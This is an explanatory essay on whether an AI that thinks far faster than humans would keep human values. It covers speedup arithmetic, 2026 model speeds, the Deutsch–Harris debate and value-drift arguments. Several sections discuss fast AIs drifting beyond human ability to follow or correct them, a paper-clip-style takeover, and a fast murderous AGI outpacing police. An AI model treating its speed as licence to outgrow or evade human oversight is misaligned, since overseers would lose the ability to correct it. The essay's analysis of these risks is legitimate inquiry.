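# Would a mind that thinks much faster than humans have different values?

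## What it means for one mind to run faster than another

One mind runs faster than another if it needs less time to do the same thinking. Among people the differences are small. One person might finish a crossword in half the time another takes, but nobody finishes it a thousand times sooner. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) suppose that a machine able to think as well as a human could also think thousands or even millions of times faster, because electronic parts switch much faster than brain cells. If a machine thought much as people do, only far faster, would it still care about the things people care about, or would the speed alone give it different aims?

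Speed is one of the few properties of an AI system that engineers can change while leaving the rest alone, and nobody can speed up a brain in this way. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the company's language model GPT-5.6 Sol now runs up to fourteen times faster than usual for a small group of customers. Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips behind the service, did not change the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), numerical precision or reasoning settings.

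### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it, and it passes equally for fast and slow minds. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done. The speedup factor, written s, connects the two. It is the number of times faster than a human brain a mind does the same thinking, so:

subjective time = s × clock time

A mind with s = 1,000 that starts work at ten in the evening has done a year's thinking by a quarter to seven the next morning. As the term is used here, a program has subjective time if it does thinking that would take a human brain some definite period, even if the program isn't conscious.

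| Speedup factor (s) | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days |
| 100 | 3.65 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |

Conversely, if a person talking to a mind with s = 1,000 pauses for ten seconds to find a word, the pause lasts nearly three hours for the mind.

Anders Sandberg begins *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, his 2018 paper on the economics and ethics of fast computing, by observing that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speeding up means that more events of one kind happen relative to events of another kind. A mind's speedup factor therefore always compares it with something that did not speed up with it, such as a motor, a harvest or another person.

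### Where the large figures come from

The figure of ten million comes from dividing a modern chip's clock speed, about a billion ticks a second (1 gigahertz), by a neuron's firing rate, about a hundred times a second. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses this figure, while James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, preferred 10,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also reach 10,000 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by allowing a thousand transistor operations for the work of one neural spike.

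The figure of a hundred firings per second in that division is a choice. Many neurons fire only about once a second and the fastest can fire about a thousand times, so the same calculation can give a billion or a million depending on which neurons are used. That makes the result a shaky basis for a forecast, and the bigger problem is that neither rate measures the speed of thought.

### Why clock rate is not speed of thought

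In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) traced how Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor whose clock ticks up to 1.41 billion times a second, carries out a single step of a language model's work. No useful calculation finishes in one tick. Language models work mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

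A large model passes its data through about a hundred layers, with at least two multiplications in each, and a layer cannot begin until the one before it has finished. Two hundred steps of 100 microseconds take 20 milliseconds and produce one token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. At that rate the model produces 50 tokens a second, with about 28 million clock ticks for each. The brain also needs many firings for each thought, but far fewer in a row. Someone who reacts to an event within 300 milliseconds has time for a few hundred firings in a row at most.

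A chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, which is how AI companies produce so much text. This raises total output but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner, since each token depends on all the tokens before it. Sandberg explains the difference with two examples. A thousand processors can add up a long list of numbers far sooner than one can, because they can each add a pair, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Extra processors hardly help to calculate the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, because each moment must be calculated from the one before. Any problem takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

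The difference between serial speed and running many copies matters a good deal for a question about values, because only serial speed gives a single mind more time to think within the same period. A thousand copies of a mind running for a day will do a thousand days of work between them, but each copy has only one day to reconsider what it wants.

Speed also depends heavily on the task. Erdil estimated that computers are at least ten orders of magnitude (powers of ten) faster than people at multiplying large whole numbers, but only about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or twenty times, faster at writing text. More general systems do more work at each step, so their steps are slower. A similar tradeoff appears among language models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which produced 65 tokens a second, with a smaller version called Spark, which produced more than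 1,000. He found that Spark got confused and misused its tools in ways the full model never would. Because Spark was doing less thinking, the ratio of the two token rates is not a true speedup factor, which compares two minds doing the same thinking.

### How fast AI systems run in 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how quickly commercial models produce text. On its *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 94 tokens a second, Gemini 4 Carbon produced 89, Claude Fable 5.1 produced 70 and GPT-6 Astra produced 67, each at one of its higher effort settings. The fastest model listed, Celeris-1, produced 1,581 tokens a second but had no score on the firm's intelligence index. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, produced 428 tokens a second and scored 14, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

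Companies also sell extra speed on their best models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page offers a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches 750 tokens a second because of the layout of its chip. An ordinary graphics processor keeps the model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them for every token. Cerebras builds a single chip from a whole silicon wafer and stores the weights beside the circuits that use them. Adding more ordinary processors does not give the same speedup, because the pieces of the model have to wait for one another after every layer, and past a certain point more hardware makes the model slower.

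For comparison, an adult reads silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speaks at about 150 and types at about 50. With three quarters of a word to the token, the ratios come out like this:

| System | Tokens per second | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 13 | 20 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 18 | 28 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 140 | 225 | 675 |
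| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 300 | 470 | 1,400 |

This table doesn't give a reliable value for s. Speaking and typing speeds depend on the mouth and fingers as much as the mind, and a person composing a difficult letter spends most of the time not typing. Models can also take a long time to begin an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes at its highest effort setting, mostly spent on reasoning, and eleven seconds at its lowest. Its token speed hardly differed between the two settings (94 and 78), but its intelligence score was 59 at the highest and 35 at the lowest. Nobody knows how many tokens of such reasoning equal one human thought.

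Timing whole tasks gives a better idea of a model's speed than counting tokens per second, and the industry has begun to do it. By 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* was comparing models by minutes per task instead, and the top scorer, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, took 41.5 minutes on average. OpenAI gave a figure of roughly 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra in a simulated test of operating a computer. A human office worker might also spend that long on a task, but neither source gives human times for the same tasks, so these figures don't yield a speedup factor.

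Faster token production also shortens a task by less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Sol on the wafer-sized chips wrote up to fourteen times faster, but it finished a set of legal, financial and engineering assignments only 5.6 times sooner, and questions from a very hard academic exam 6.9 times sooner, by Cerebras's own measurements. The reason is a piece of arithmetic known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job speeds up k times and the remainder does not speed up at all, the whole job speeds up by

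1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If k is 14 and the result is 5.6, p is about 0.88. Assuming the model really did write tokens fourteen times as fast, about 12 per cent of the original time went on other things, such as waiting for tools to run. Even a model that wrote tokens instantly would then finish those assignments less than nine times as fast as the original.

So the speedups people use in 2026 are closer to the top rows of the first table than to the bottom ones. Erdil went further in 2024 and held that there was no meaningful sense in which models thought faster than humans. He argued that the brain performs perhaps a million billion operations a second, enough to run the language models of that time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. That is a fair point about how much computing a brain does, but a person with that capacity still takes all morning to write a report, so it does not settle how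 long a mind takes over a thought.

None of these speeds is an upper limit. In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips calculated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a model might run one to two million times faster than a brain. A model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one leading chip. Erdil answered that a brain-sized version on a single slab would be more than a kilometre across, and that light could cross a kilometre only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer proposed splitting it into thousands of linked chips, but conceded that such speed would be of little use while cameras and motors stayed slow.

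Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) argues that much larger gains could come from less exotic steps: smaller and terser models, hotter and faster chips, and eventually chips with one model's weights built into the wiring. Gwern guesses that a programming task that took a fast system 1.5 seconds at the time might one day take ten milliseconds. A factor of 1,000 is therefore reasonable to consider, but it is a guess about future engineering and can't be calculated by dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate.

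### Copied minds and trained minds, ends and means

Emulations and trained AIs are different kinds of machine, but both could have a high speedup factor. An emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. Emulations of people remain hypothetical, but one made from a sufficiently detailed brain scan would remember the original's childhood and laugh at the same jokes. A trained AI, such as the language models above, gets its behaviour from training on data and isn't modelled on any individual brain.

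For an emulation, s has an exact meaning because the program goes through the same steps as the brain, and we can count how many it completes per second. For a trained AI, s is always a rough figure for a particular kind of work, because the system may reach the same answer by steps no human takes. People arguing about fast minds often switch between the two. Someone who pictures a sped-up person is picturing an emulation, but the fast systems that companies sell are all trained AI.

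"Values" also needs splitting into final values, which are things a mind wants for their own sake, and instrumental preferences, which are things it wants because they help it get something else. A mother wants her daughter's happiness for its own sake. She also wants the number 12 bus to run on time, because her daughter takes it to school. If the family moves next door to the school, she stops caring about the bus, but her final values haven't changed.

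Speed would change many instrumental preferences. A mind with s = 1,000 would dislike telephone calls, since every exchange of sentences would take hours of its subjective time, and it would rather send one long message than hold a conversation. It would have reason to plan for the failure of a hard disk that a person would expect to outlast the job. A human in the same position would do the same. The disagreement that matters is about final values, such as whether the mother, sped up a thousandfold, would still want her daughter to be happy.

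### Lives of a month and lives of eighty thousand years

The idea of a mind on a different time scale is older than the computer. In an 1860 lecture in St Petersburg, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer took a human life of eighty years, about 29,000 days, and imagined all its impressions squeezed into a thousandth of the time. The person would live for 29 days, see the moon go through its phases once and, if born in summer, know of winter only from other people. Shortened by another factor of a thousand, the life would last about forty minutes, and the person would think grass and flowers were as permanent as mountains seem to us. Von Baer also imagined the same impressions spread over 80,000 years, so that day and night would flicker past and plants would visibly shoot up.

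William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, borrowed these calculations for the chapter on the perception of time in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined people who could distinguish 10,000 events in a second instead of barely ten. To them, the sun would stand still in the sky, and animals would move so slowly that their movements would have to be inferred. To a being a thousand times slower than us, mushrooms would seem to appear from nothing and the sun would streak across the sky like a meteor. James thought it rash to deny that such differences, apart from the enormous lifespans, exist somewhere in the animal kingdom.

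Von Baer's first imaginary person has s = 1,000, and the physics of sensing supports part of his picture. Sandberg notes that a camera that samples the world more often catches less light in each sample, so the world looks dim and noisy, as well as slow, to a fast enough sensor. Von Baer shortened this person's life to a month, in the same proportion as he sped up the mind, so the person has exactly as many experiences as anyone else. But an AI that runs for a calendar year at s = 1,000 gets a thousand subjective years, far more than any human has had.

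Von Baer wanted to show that nature's apparent permanence depends on the observer's time scale, and James was interested in how long a moment feels. Both described what a quick or slow creature would see in the sky, but neither asked what such a creature would want.

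## The case that a faster mind would keep human values

Two arguments support the view that a mind like ours would keep caring about the same things if it ran faster. The first is based only on how computers work, while the second, from the physicist David Deutsch, depends on a theory of what morality is.

### The same steps, sooner

A program runs as a series of steps. At each step the computer takes the program's current state (everything it is holding in memory), adds any new input, and works out the next state. If xₙ is the state after n steps and uₙ is the input that arrives then, the next state is

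xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ)

where f is the rule the program follows. If each step takes τ seconds, the program reaches state xₙ after nτ seconds of clock time. Running it s times faster replaces τ with τ/s, but τ appears nowhere in f. Two copies that start in the same state and get the same inputs at the same steps will therefore pass through the same states in the same order. Whatever the slow copy decides at its billionth step, the fast copy decides at its billionth step too.

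Suppose the mother who wants her daughter to be happy becomes an emulation. At ordinary speed, she spends three hours one evening deciding whether to encourage her daughter to take a job abroad. She decides to do so because she can see how much her daughter wants it. At s = 1,000, she goes through the same memories and worries and reaches the same answer in eleven seconds. The shorter time could not make her care less at any point in the calculation.

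Some programs use random numbers, so two runs can differ even at the same speed. For these programs, the argument applies to the odds of each choice. The randomness makes little difference in principle. Deutsch (2019) points out in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an artificial mind that relied on random numbers would be the same kind of mind if it took them from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output only looks random.

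A language model can already run at two speeds. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, developers can add one setting to a request to run the same model faster, with no change to its intelligence or capabilities. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the text so far, not on how long the last token took. If the model at normal speed would advise someone to own up to a mistake at work in 80 answers out of 100, the fast version would also do so in about 80. Anthropic labels each response with the speed it ran at, because readers couldn't tell from the wording.

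Chips round off numbers, and arranging the same arithmetic differently can change the rounding. This occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but the changes don't systematically favor kind or cruel outputs.

The argument doesn't cover two changes that are easy to mistake for a change of speed. Switching to a smaller, quicker model such as Spark changes the program, and a higher effort setting gives a model more steps instead of faster ones.

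The computational argument applies only to minds that have taken the same number of steps, and a fast mind takes far more steps in a year. After one calendar year at s = 1,000, the mother will have the values she would have reached after a thousand years of thinking at ordinary speed, given the same inputs. Nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, so nobody knows what those values would be. People who expect value drift can therefore accept the argument and still expect her values to change beyond recognition within a year.

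### A fast mind in a slow world

The fast copy must also receive the same inputs at the same steps, and the outside world won't supply them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considers a virtual world full of simulated people and what happens when minds and their surroundings speed up together or separately. If the whole world speeds up along with its inhabitants, they can't detect the change unless they can observe our world, where everything would seem to slow down.

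If a mind speeds up but the world around it doesn't, it gets less information for each hour of its own thinking and has more time to consider that information. Hutter expected such a mind to make better-reasoned but less informed decisions, and suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with so little information.

The shortage would be severe. At s = 1,000, one day's newspaper has to last nearly three subjective years, and a fast mother whose daughter phones every Sunday hears from her once every nineteen. Her love might not survive that. But a mother at ordinary speed who heard from her daughter every nineteen years could lose her love in the same way. Separation would have changed the fast mother, and her speed would matter only because it caused the separation.

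A language model answering a single question meets the condition, because the whole question arrives before the first token of the answer. A model that works with other programs may not meet it. If it starts a ten-minute software test and keeps checking for the result, a faster version has time to check more often. It would read "still running" more times, and might give up on a test that the slower version would have waited for.

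Emulations could avoid the isolation by living in a virtual world with others running at the same speed, but this wouldn't keep their society from changing. Hutter thought competition for computing power would soon fill such a world with inhabitants whose main goal was to get more of it.

So the computational argument rules out speed as a direct cause of new values. Any change has to come from the extra thinking or from what the mind hears while it thinks. The argument applies whatever values the mind starts with, whether selfish or caring. Deutsch made a bolder argument, that a fast mind would start with values close to ours and that we could follow it as it revised them.

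### Teenagers with a 20,000-year head start

In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Waking Up, 2016), a conversation transcribed on Sam Harris's website, Deutsch discussed artificial intelligence with Harris, a writer who had begun to worry that machines might improve themselves and get away from us. Deutsch said that a full AI would be a program that could create knowledge, which would make it a person, and that its culture would at first be ours. He said the fear of AIs getting away from us was the same as parents' fear of wayward teenagers. People had always tried to stop the young from having different ideas, he argued, and he expected a slave revolt if they shackled AIs in the same way.

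Harris imagined the teenagers thinking a million times faster than we do, at the same level of intelligence. A week would give them roughly 20,000 years to scheme. The difference in speed alone could make their goals move away from ours very quickly.

Deutsch supposed that the teenagers begin well-disposed towards us and share our values, though he accepted that getting people to share the values civilization needs is a big problem. He said they would reach 20,000 years of thinking gradually, and when they had done only one year, they would want to take us along with them. Even if they were five years ahead, we could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the rest. He said only a difference in hardware could make them diverge.

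Harris objected that all this could happen in "minutes or hours, not years". He was right about the arithmetic, since at s = 1,000,000 the teenagers finish one year of thinking in 32 seconds and five years in under three minutes.

Deutsch replied that the technology to make it happen in minutes would come after the technology to make it happen in years. The earlier technology would be brain add-ons, which people could use too. But Harris wondered whether the order might be reversed. Building a superhuman AI might be easier than working out how the brain encodes thoughts, and we might need the AI to tell us how to connect ourselves to it. By then we could be facing "an angry little god in a box" whose goals had moved away from ours without our noticing.

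Deutsch found this implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. He said Harris was describing the difference between our values and those our descendants would have in 20,000 years if nobody ever invented AI. Their values would presumably be alien to us. We might think them horrible, just as people 20,000 years ago might have been horrified by parts of our society that are perfectly all right.

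Harris thought his own scenario was worse for two reasons. First, we would be there when it happened, and the AI might not be able to get what it wanted while we survived. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the world into paper clips, and imagined an AI that had found a better use for the atoms in our bodies. Second, he thought the AI might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy whatever replaced us.

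Deutsch doubted that a superintelligence would ever run short of atoms, but his main reply was that any creative mind, conscious or not, must have a morality, because it has to decide what to do. He said that morality is a set of ideas that people get by correcting errors in earlier ideas. The paper-clip story assumes that morality rests on a bottom layer of rules that nothing can change, and Deutsch said that no knowledge has that structure. We start life with certain desires and fears and begin to change them straight away. Some people choose celibacy, and parachutists turn an inborn fear of heights into fun because they know the parachute will probably open. Harris added that no man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, although doing so would spread his genes widely.

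Deutsch added that an AI's morality would begin as ours, and that the AI would change it when it thought the changes were improvements. Harris asked whether this assumed that the designers would copy us. Deutsch replied, "We have no culture other than ours."

Harris pointed out that people could still build a paper-clip maximizer if they were stupid enough, and Deutsch agreed. Deutsch said that our culture has ways of catching such mistakes, but they aren't perfect, and no magical force for good will prevent bad things from happening. He had said at the start of the interview that nothing guarantees the survival of civilization. When Harris checked, Deutsch confirmed that he was not claiming that the laws of computation ruled out the nightmare scenario. He said a good outcome is available "if we play our cards right", and he found it plausible that we would and also plausible that we wouldn't.

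The comparison with our descendants is a good answer to anyone who fears strange values as such. Most people don't worry about the customs of the year 22,000, and if a fast mind reached those customs by honest reflection, it is hard to say why reaching them sooner would make them worse. But the comparison doesn't answer Harris's point that we would still be alive when the values changed. Our distant descendants can't do anything to us. People who live through gradual cultural change can also resist each step, and they raise the generation that takes the next one. The parents in Harris's example wouldn't have that chance, because within a week they would be living with the values of the year 22,000.

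### What the argument depends on

Deutsch bases his case on the principle that one universal computer can do any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. He holds that the brain is such a computer, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, would have no ideas that people could not understand. A fast mind that changed its morality would have reasons for the change, and we could therefore, in principle, learn what they were.

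Deutsch's argument also depends on people being able to match an AGI's speed. He says it is "a fallacy" to especially fear AGIs running on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. In the 2022 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel questioned whether anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. In Sana's 2025 interview, also titled *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that a very fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

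But owning a fast computer is not the same as having a fast mind. Amdahl's law applies to people as well as chips. If half of a job still happens in someone's head, no computer can make that person more than twice as fast at it. Deutsch told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with language models. Deciding what to value is probably among the last things anyone would hand over to a machine, and a person who did so would no longer be checking the machine's values against their own.

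In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker challenged the claim that a creative mind must be able to revise its goals. He could see why a problem-solver would need unlimited knowledge, but not why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch replied that someone who built a machine in 1900 to find new ways of making electricity could not have known that the answer would involve uranium. If they had made the machine incapable of thinking about uranium, it would have got stuck. Deutsch added that the machine would also have had to choose between steam, batteries and sunlight, and would have needed values it could change to do so.

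This example supports less than Deutsch wants it to. A preference for steam over sunlight is instrumental, and any competent machine would have to change it as the evidence came in. The machine could do so while keeping cheap electricity as its final goal throughout. Pinker had in mind something like a thermostat, which always works towards the same temperature, and Deutsch replied that a thermostat is not creative. Whether great intelligence can go with any goal at all depends on how a mind is made, not on how fast it thinks.

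Deutsch also argues that a paper-clip machine should lose to people who can think freely, because the more narrowly a mind's creativity is confined, the worse it gets at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. That could well be true of a person with an obsession. The argument is less reassuring when the machine has a million times longer than people do to think about each difficulty.

The freedom that is supposed to keep an AGI from single-mindedly making paper clips also lets it give up the values it began with. Deutsch acknowledges this, writing that there is no way of proving from an AGI's initial state "what it won't eventually think, short of running it". He expects the practice of arguing about values and correcting them to last, but he is fairly relaxed about what happens to any particular value. So he thinks a fast mind would keep human values only in the sense that it would keep debating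 and revising them, as humans do.

That expectation depends on moral ideas being right or wrong in roughly the way scientific ideas are. If they are, two minds that both correct their errors should be able to settle their differences by argument. Lance Bush, a psychology lecturer, asked why criticism should make people's moral values converge when nobody expects it to make them agree on a favourite colour. His objection appears in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a selection of readers' objections to Deutsch's philosophy published by the blogger Richard Meadows, who accepts much of that philosophy. Deutsch's own examples don't help him answer Bush. The list he gave Harris included both people who decide never to eat and people who eat far more than is good for them, and these two groups have overruled an inborn desire in opposite directions.

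His view of history is also a problem for his argument. He told Harris that a tradition of criticism had arisen several times but survived only once, in the European Enlightenment. For most of the time before that, people had minds as capable as ours, and almost nothing improved. If that is right, thousands of years of thinking time do little good by themselves. A group of fast minds might spend 20,000 subjective years correcting their mistakes, or they might quickly settle into a rigid cult.

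Finally, Deutsch's reassurance assumes that the AGI starts from our culture. That seems safe to assume about emulations, which would keep their originals' upbringing. It is also true of trained AI in one sense, since language models learn from human writing. But Deutsch doesn't count language models as people. He told Sana that they are going in a great direction, but one almost opposite to the AGI direction. So, whether or not he is right, he didn't intend his reassurance to cover the fast systems that companies sell today.

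### One year at a time

Deutsch's reply to the million-fold teenagers divides a gap of 20,000 years into 20,000 gaps of one year, each easy to bridge. But small gaps add up. Every generation in England could talk to its grandparents, yet an English speaker today can't read *Beowulf*, a poem about a thousand years old, without lessons or a translation.

For each gap to stay small, people have to cross it before the next one opens. Suppose they can take in r years of the fast minds' thinking per clock year. After t clock years, the fast minds are ahead by

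gap = (s − r) × t

With s at a million, the time it takes for the gap to reach the five years that Deutsch thought manageable looks like this:

| Years of new thinking people can follow per clock year (r) | Time until the gap is five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 minutes |
| 2 | 2.6 minutes |
| 500,000 | 5.3 minutes |
| 900,000 | 26 minutes |
| 999,999 | 5 years |

Against million-fold minds, people who become half a million times faster gain less than three minutes before they are five years behind. Only near-equal speed keeps the two groups together. Deutsch's reply holds up better at lower speeds. With s = 10, people without any help take nearly seven months to fall five years behind, and brain add-ons that arrived in that time could make a real difference. His case therefore depends heavily on add-ons arriving before million-fold minds do.

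Deutsch mentioned another answer in passing, which is that the teenagers would like to take us along. If they want that enough, they can wait. A program running a million times faster than a human would experience an hour's conversation as 114 years, but it can slow down while talking to someone. Hutter imagined fast minds doing this, passing information to outsiders at the highest rate a human brain could digest. He thought it could only last a short while before intelligent contact became impossible. A group of fast minds that waited for us would also risk being overtaken by a group that didn't.

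Deutsch's theory of learning implies a longer wait. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a podcast interview (Naval, 2024), he said that learning is always a creative act in the learner's mind, so nobody can transfer an idea directly to someone else. If he is right, even the most patient and brilliant teacher can't get a moral idea across faster than the listener can think it through.

The pace of outside events also limits fast minds. Deutsch told Sana that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get through ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data will still wait three years. If moral knowledge grows by finding errors, as Deutsch believes, people will find some of those errors only when they try to live by an idea. It takes about thirty years, for example, to find out how a new way of raising children affects them. The teenagers in Harris's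 example would have 20,000 years to reflect but would see only a week of events. Their values might stay closer to ours than they would after 20,000 years of real history. But the teenagers might also reason their way to something dreadful and lack the experience they would need to recognize it.

Meadows discussed this with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host a podcast about Deutsch's kind of philosophy. Masrani argued that speed matters little because a person with a laptop is already "thinking" at the speed of silicon, and the need for experiments holds everybody back equally. To find out why we sleep, for example, a researcher of any speed has to recruit participants and build equipment. Chugg answered that people still do most creative thinking in their own heads. He asked Masrani to imagine a copy of the Earth where everyone had a silicon brain running near the speed of light, and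 suggested that the two societies would diverge rapidly. Masrani agreed, but still thought the step from a person with a computer to an AGI was small.

### A murderer who thinks at light speed

Several of Meadows's readers objected that some human values are murderous, which is a problem even if both arguments succeed. A reader called Jacob pointed out that serial killers think at human speed, and that we can lock them up. A fast AGI with a serial killer's values would still be the kind of mind Deutsch describes, a person who can be persuaded by good arguments, but it would be far more dangerous. If anything, the computational argument makes the problem worse, because it implies that speeding up a murderer's mind would leave the murderous values in place.

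Deutsch accepts that some AGIs would be bad. In a 2012 essay, *Creative blocks*, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and could do enormous harm by turning to evil. He expected the battle between good and evil ideas to continue "regardless of the hardware". His remedy is to give AGIs full rights and bring them up as members of our society, and he thinks we are already very good at bringing up children as members of society. In Walker's dialogue, he told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

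In a world of eight billion people, that makes about eighty such people. We survive them partly because each has only one lifetime to plan in, and because the police think as fast as they do. If one more ran at s = 1,000,000 and nobody on the other side had sped up, that person would have about 18,000 subjective years to prepare in the six and a half days before the first police briefing on the case. Deutsch would say that somebody would have sped up, since the courts and the police could buy the same hardware. A fast murderer would also need slow things such as keys, chemicals and lorries.

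Meadows did not think this was enough. He still believes that an AGI would be the same kind of thing as us and could teach us whatever it knew. But he sided with Chugg about speed, because a mind that had read every book could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed to test anything. He admitted he could not prove that such a mind would be no more dangerous than an ordinary human psychopath. He now hopes that people will build very capable AI tools but, at least for now, fail to create a successor species.

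## The case that extra thinking time would carry its values away

A faster mind takes more steps of thinking each year, so its values have more chances to change, even if speed alters no single step. People's values shift as they think, learn and mix with others. A gradual shift of this kind in a mind's final values is called value drift.

Harris's teenagers drifted away from their parents simply because they had 20,000 years to do so. A fuller argument needs an account of why values change and how much they are likely to change.

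### A budget for change

Sandberg approaches the question through identity. Any complex system that learns from the world also changes itself as it takes in information, forgets some of it, reorganises, breaks down or makes copies. After enough change, it may no longer be the same thing in the ways that people cared about. Sandberg thinks this depends on "the amount of change", not on how long the change took. He calls the amount a system can undergo while remaining itself its "change budget", which faster information processing uses up sooner.

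On this view, an emulation switched off for a century keeps its values, while one that runs at 1,000 times human speed over a weekend has five and a half years to change them.

Sandberg also says that a system may survive a gradual transformation but lose its identity if the same transformation happens all at once. He compares this with Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), a book about the distress people feel when too much changes in too short a time. This is in tension with the first claim, because the pace of change wouldn't matter if only the amount counted.

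Suppose the emulated mother runs at s = 1,000, so that nineteen subjective years pass between one of her daughter's Sunday phone calls and the next. In that time she slowly changes her views on religion, work and what she owes her family, and she can give a reason for every step. To her daughter, who spoke to her last week, she now seems like a stranger. Whether the mother has exceeded her budget depends on whether the change is measured over her nineteen years or her daughter's week. Sandberg partly allows for this, since he says that the important parts of an identity depend on the observer as well as the system.

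He gives no unit for the budget and no way to measure how much of it is left, so we can't use it to work out how fast is too fast. Some thinking also might not use it up. If the mother had spent the nineteen years on chess problems, she might have been as fond of her daughter as ever when she came to the phone. The idea is useful mainly as a reminder to count changes rather than hours, but someone still has to work out how much change an hour of thinking brings.

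### Three days for a reply

Cannell (2011), in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, proposed a cause of drift that has more to do with distance than with anything inside the mind. Every group of people keeps producing new ideas and slightly altering its old ones. Whether two groups stay alike depends on how quickly these changes cross from one to the other. Cannell, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, compared the time a message takes with the time a mind needs for one basic step of thought, which he put at about a millisecond for people because neurons can't fire much faster than that:

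ratio = message delay ÷ time for one step of thought

When messengers took months to cross a continent on foot, the ratio was above 10⁹. Groups changed their words and beliefs far faster than they could tell one another, so cultures split and dialects grew into separate languages. A message now takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world, which brings the ratio down to about 10². Cannell thought cultures had probably begun to converge, though he admitted this is hard to measure.

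Speeding up a mind shortens its steps of thought but does nothing for the message, which already travels at close to the speed of light. The ratio therefore rises in proportion to s. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, it works out like this:

| Speedup factor (s) | Ratio of delay to thought time | Delay in subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people today) | 2.5 × 10² | a quarter of a second |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 4 minutes |
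| 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 8 years |

Cannell compared the million-fold mind to the Roman Empire, or to America before the telegraph, and the billion-fold mind to prehistory. The first comparison slightly overstates the communication delay, since the Pony Express took about ten days to cross the American West. The second understates it, because the billion-fold mind would experience a delay of eight years, longer than any prehistoric messenger's journey. Sandberg argues that an empire can't hold a province that is able to rebel and dig in before the army arrives. Cannell also doubted that a world government, or even a modern market, could survive at the highest speeds.

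Minds running a million times faster than ours would lose touch with one another as well as with us. They could hold a live conversation only with minds in the same building. Each connection would also carry a million times less data per subjective second, so a very fast line would seem as slow as an old telephone modem. Cannell expected such minds to keep their own copy of most of the internet, and each copy would go out of date in its own way. If he is right, we shouldn't expect all fast minds to have the same values, because a group in London and a group in Tokyo might drift in different directions within hours.

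One of Cannell's figures is wrong. For a mind sped up a million times, light covers 300 metres in a subjective second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. For a mind sped up a billion times, light covers 30 centimetres, but the post gives 300 centimetres. The error seems to come from the distance light travels during one tick of a 100-gigahertz chip, which is 3 millimetres, not 3 centimetres. The correct figure helps Cannell's argument. He thought a billion-fold mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer for its parts to work together, but light would need about a subjective second to cross even that.

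Something like this already happens on the stock market. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that trading machines decide so quickly that they can't usefully query a similar machine more than a few kilometres away, because prices move before the answer arrives.

Most of the other readers wanted to argue about whether fast minds would bother with space travel, but several found weak points in the comparison with history. One who knew historical linguistics agreed that languages split but rejected Cannell's suggestion that all of them show traces of a single ancestor, since chance alone produces plenty of similar words. The reader also said that linguists can prove beyond doubt that two languages are related and still have little idea when they separated. The common ancestor of most European languages is more than about 4,000 years old, and the reader considered anything more exact doubtful,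 including Cannell's five to six thousand years. This objection makes it harder to use languages to measure how far groups drift in a thousand years of thinking, but it isn't evidence against the claim that separated groups diverge.

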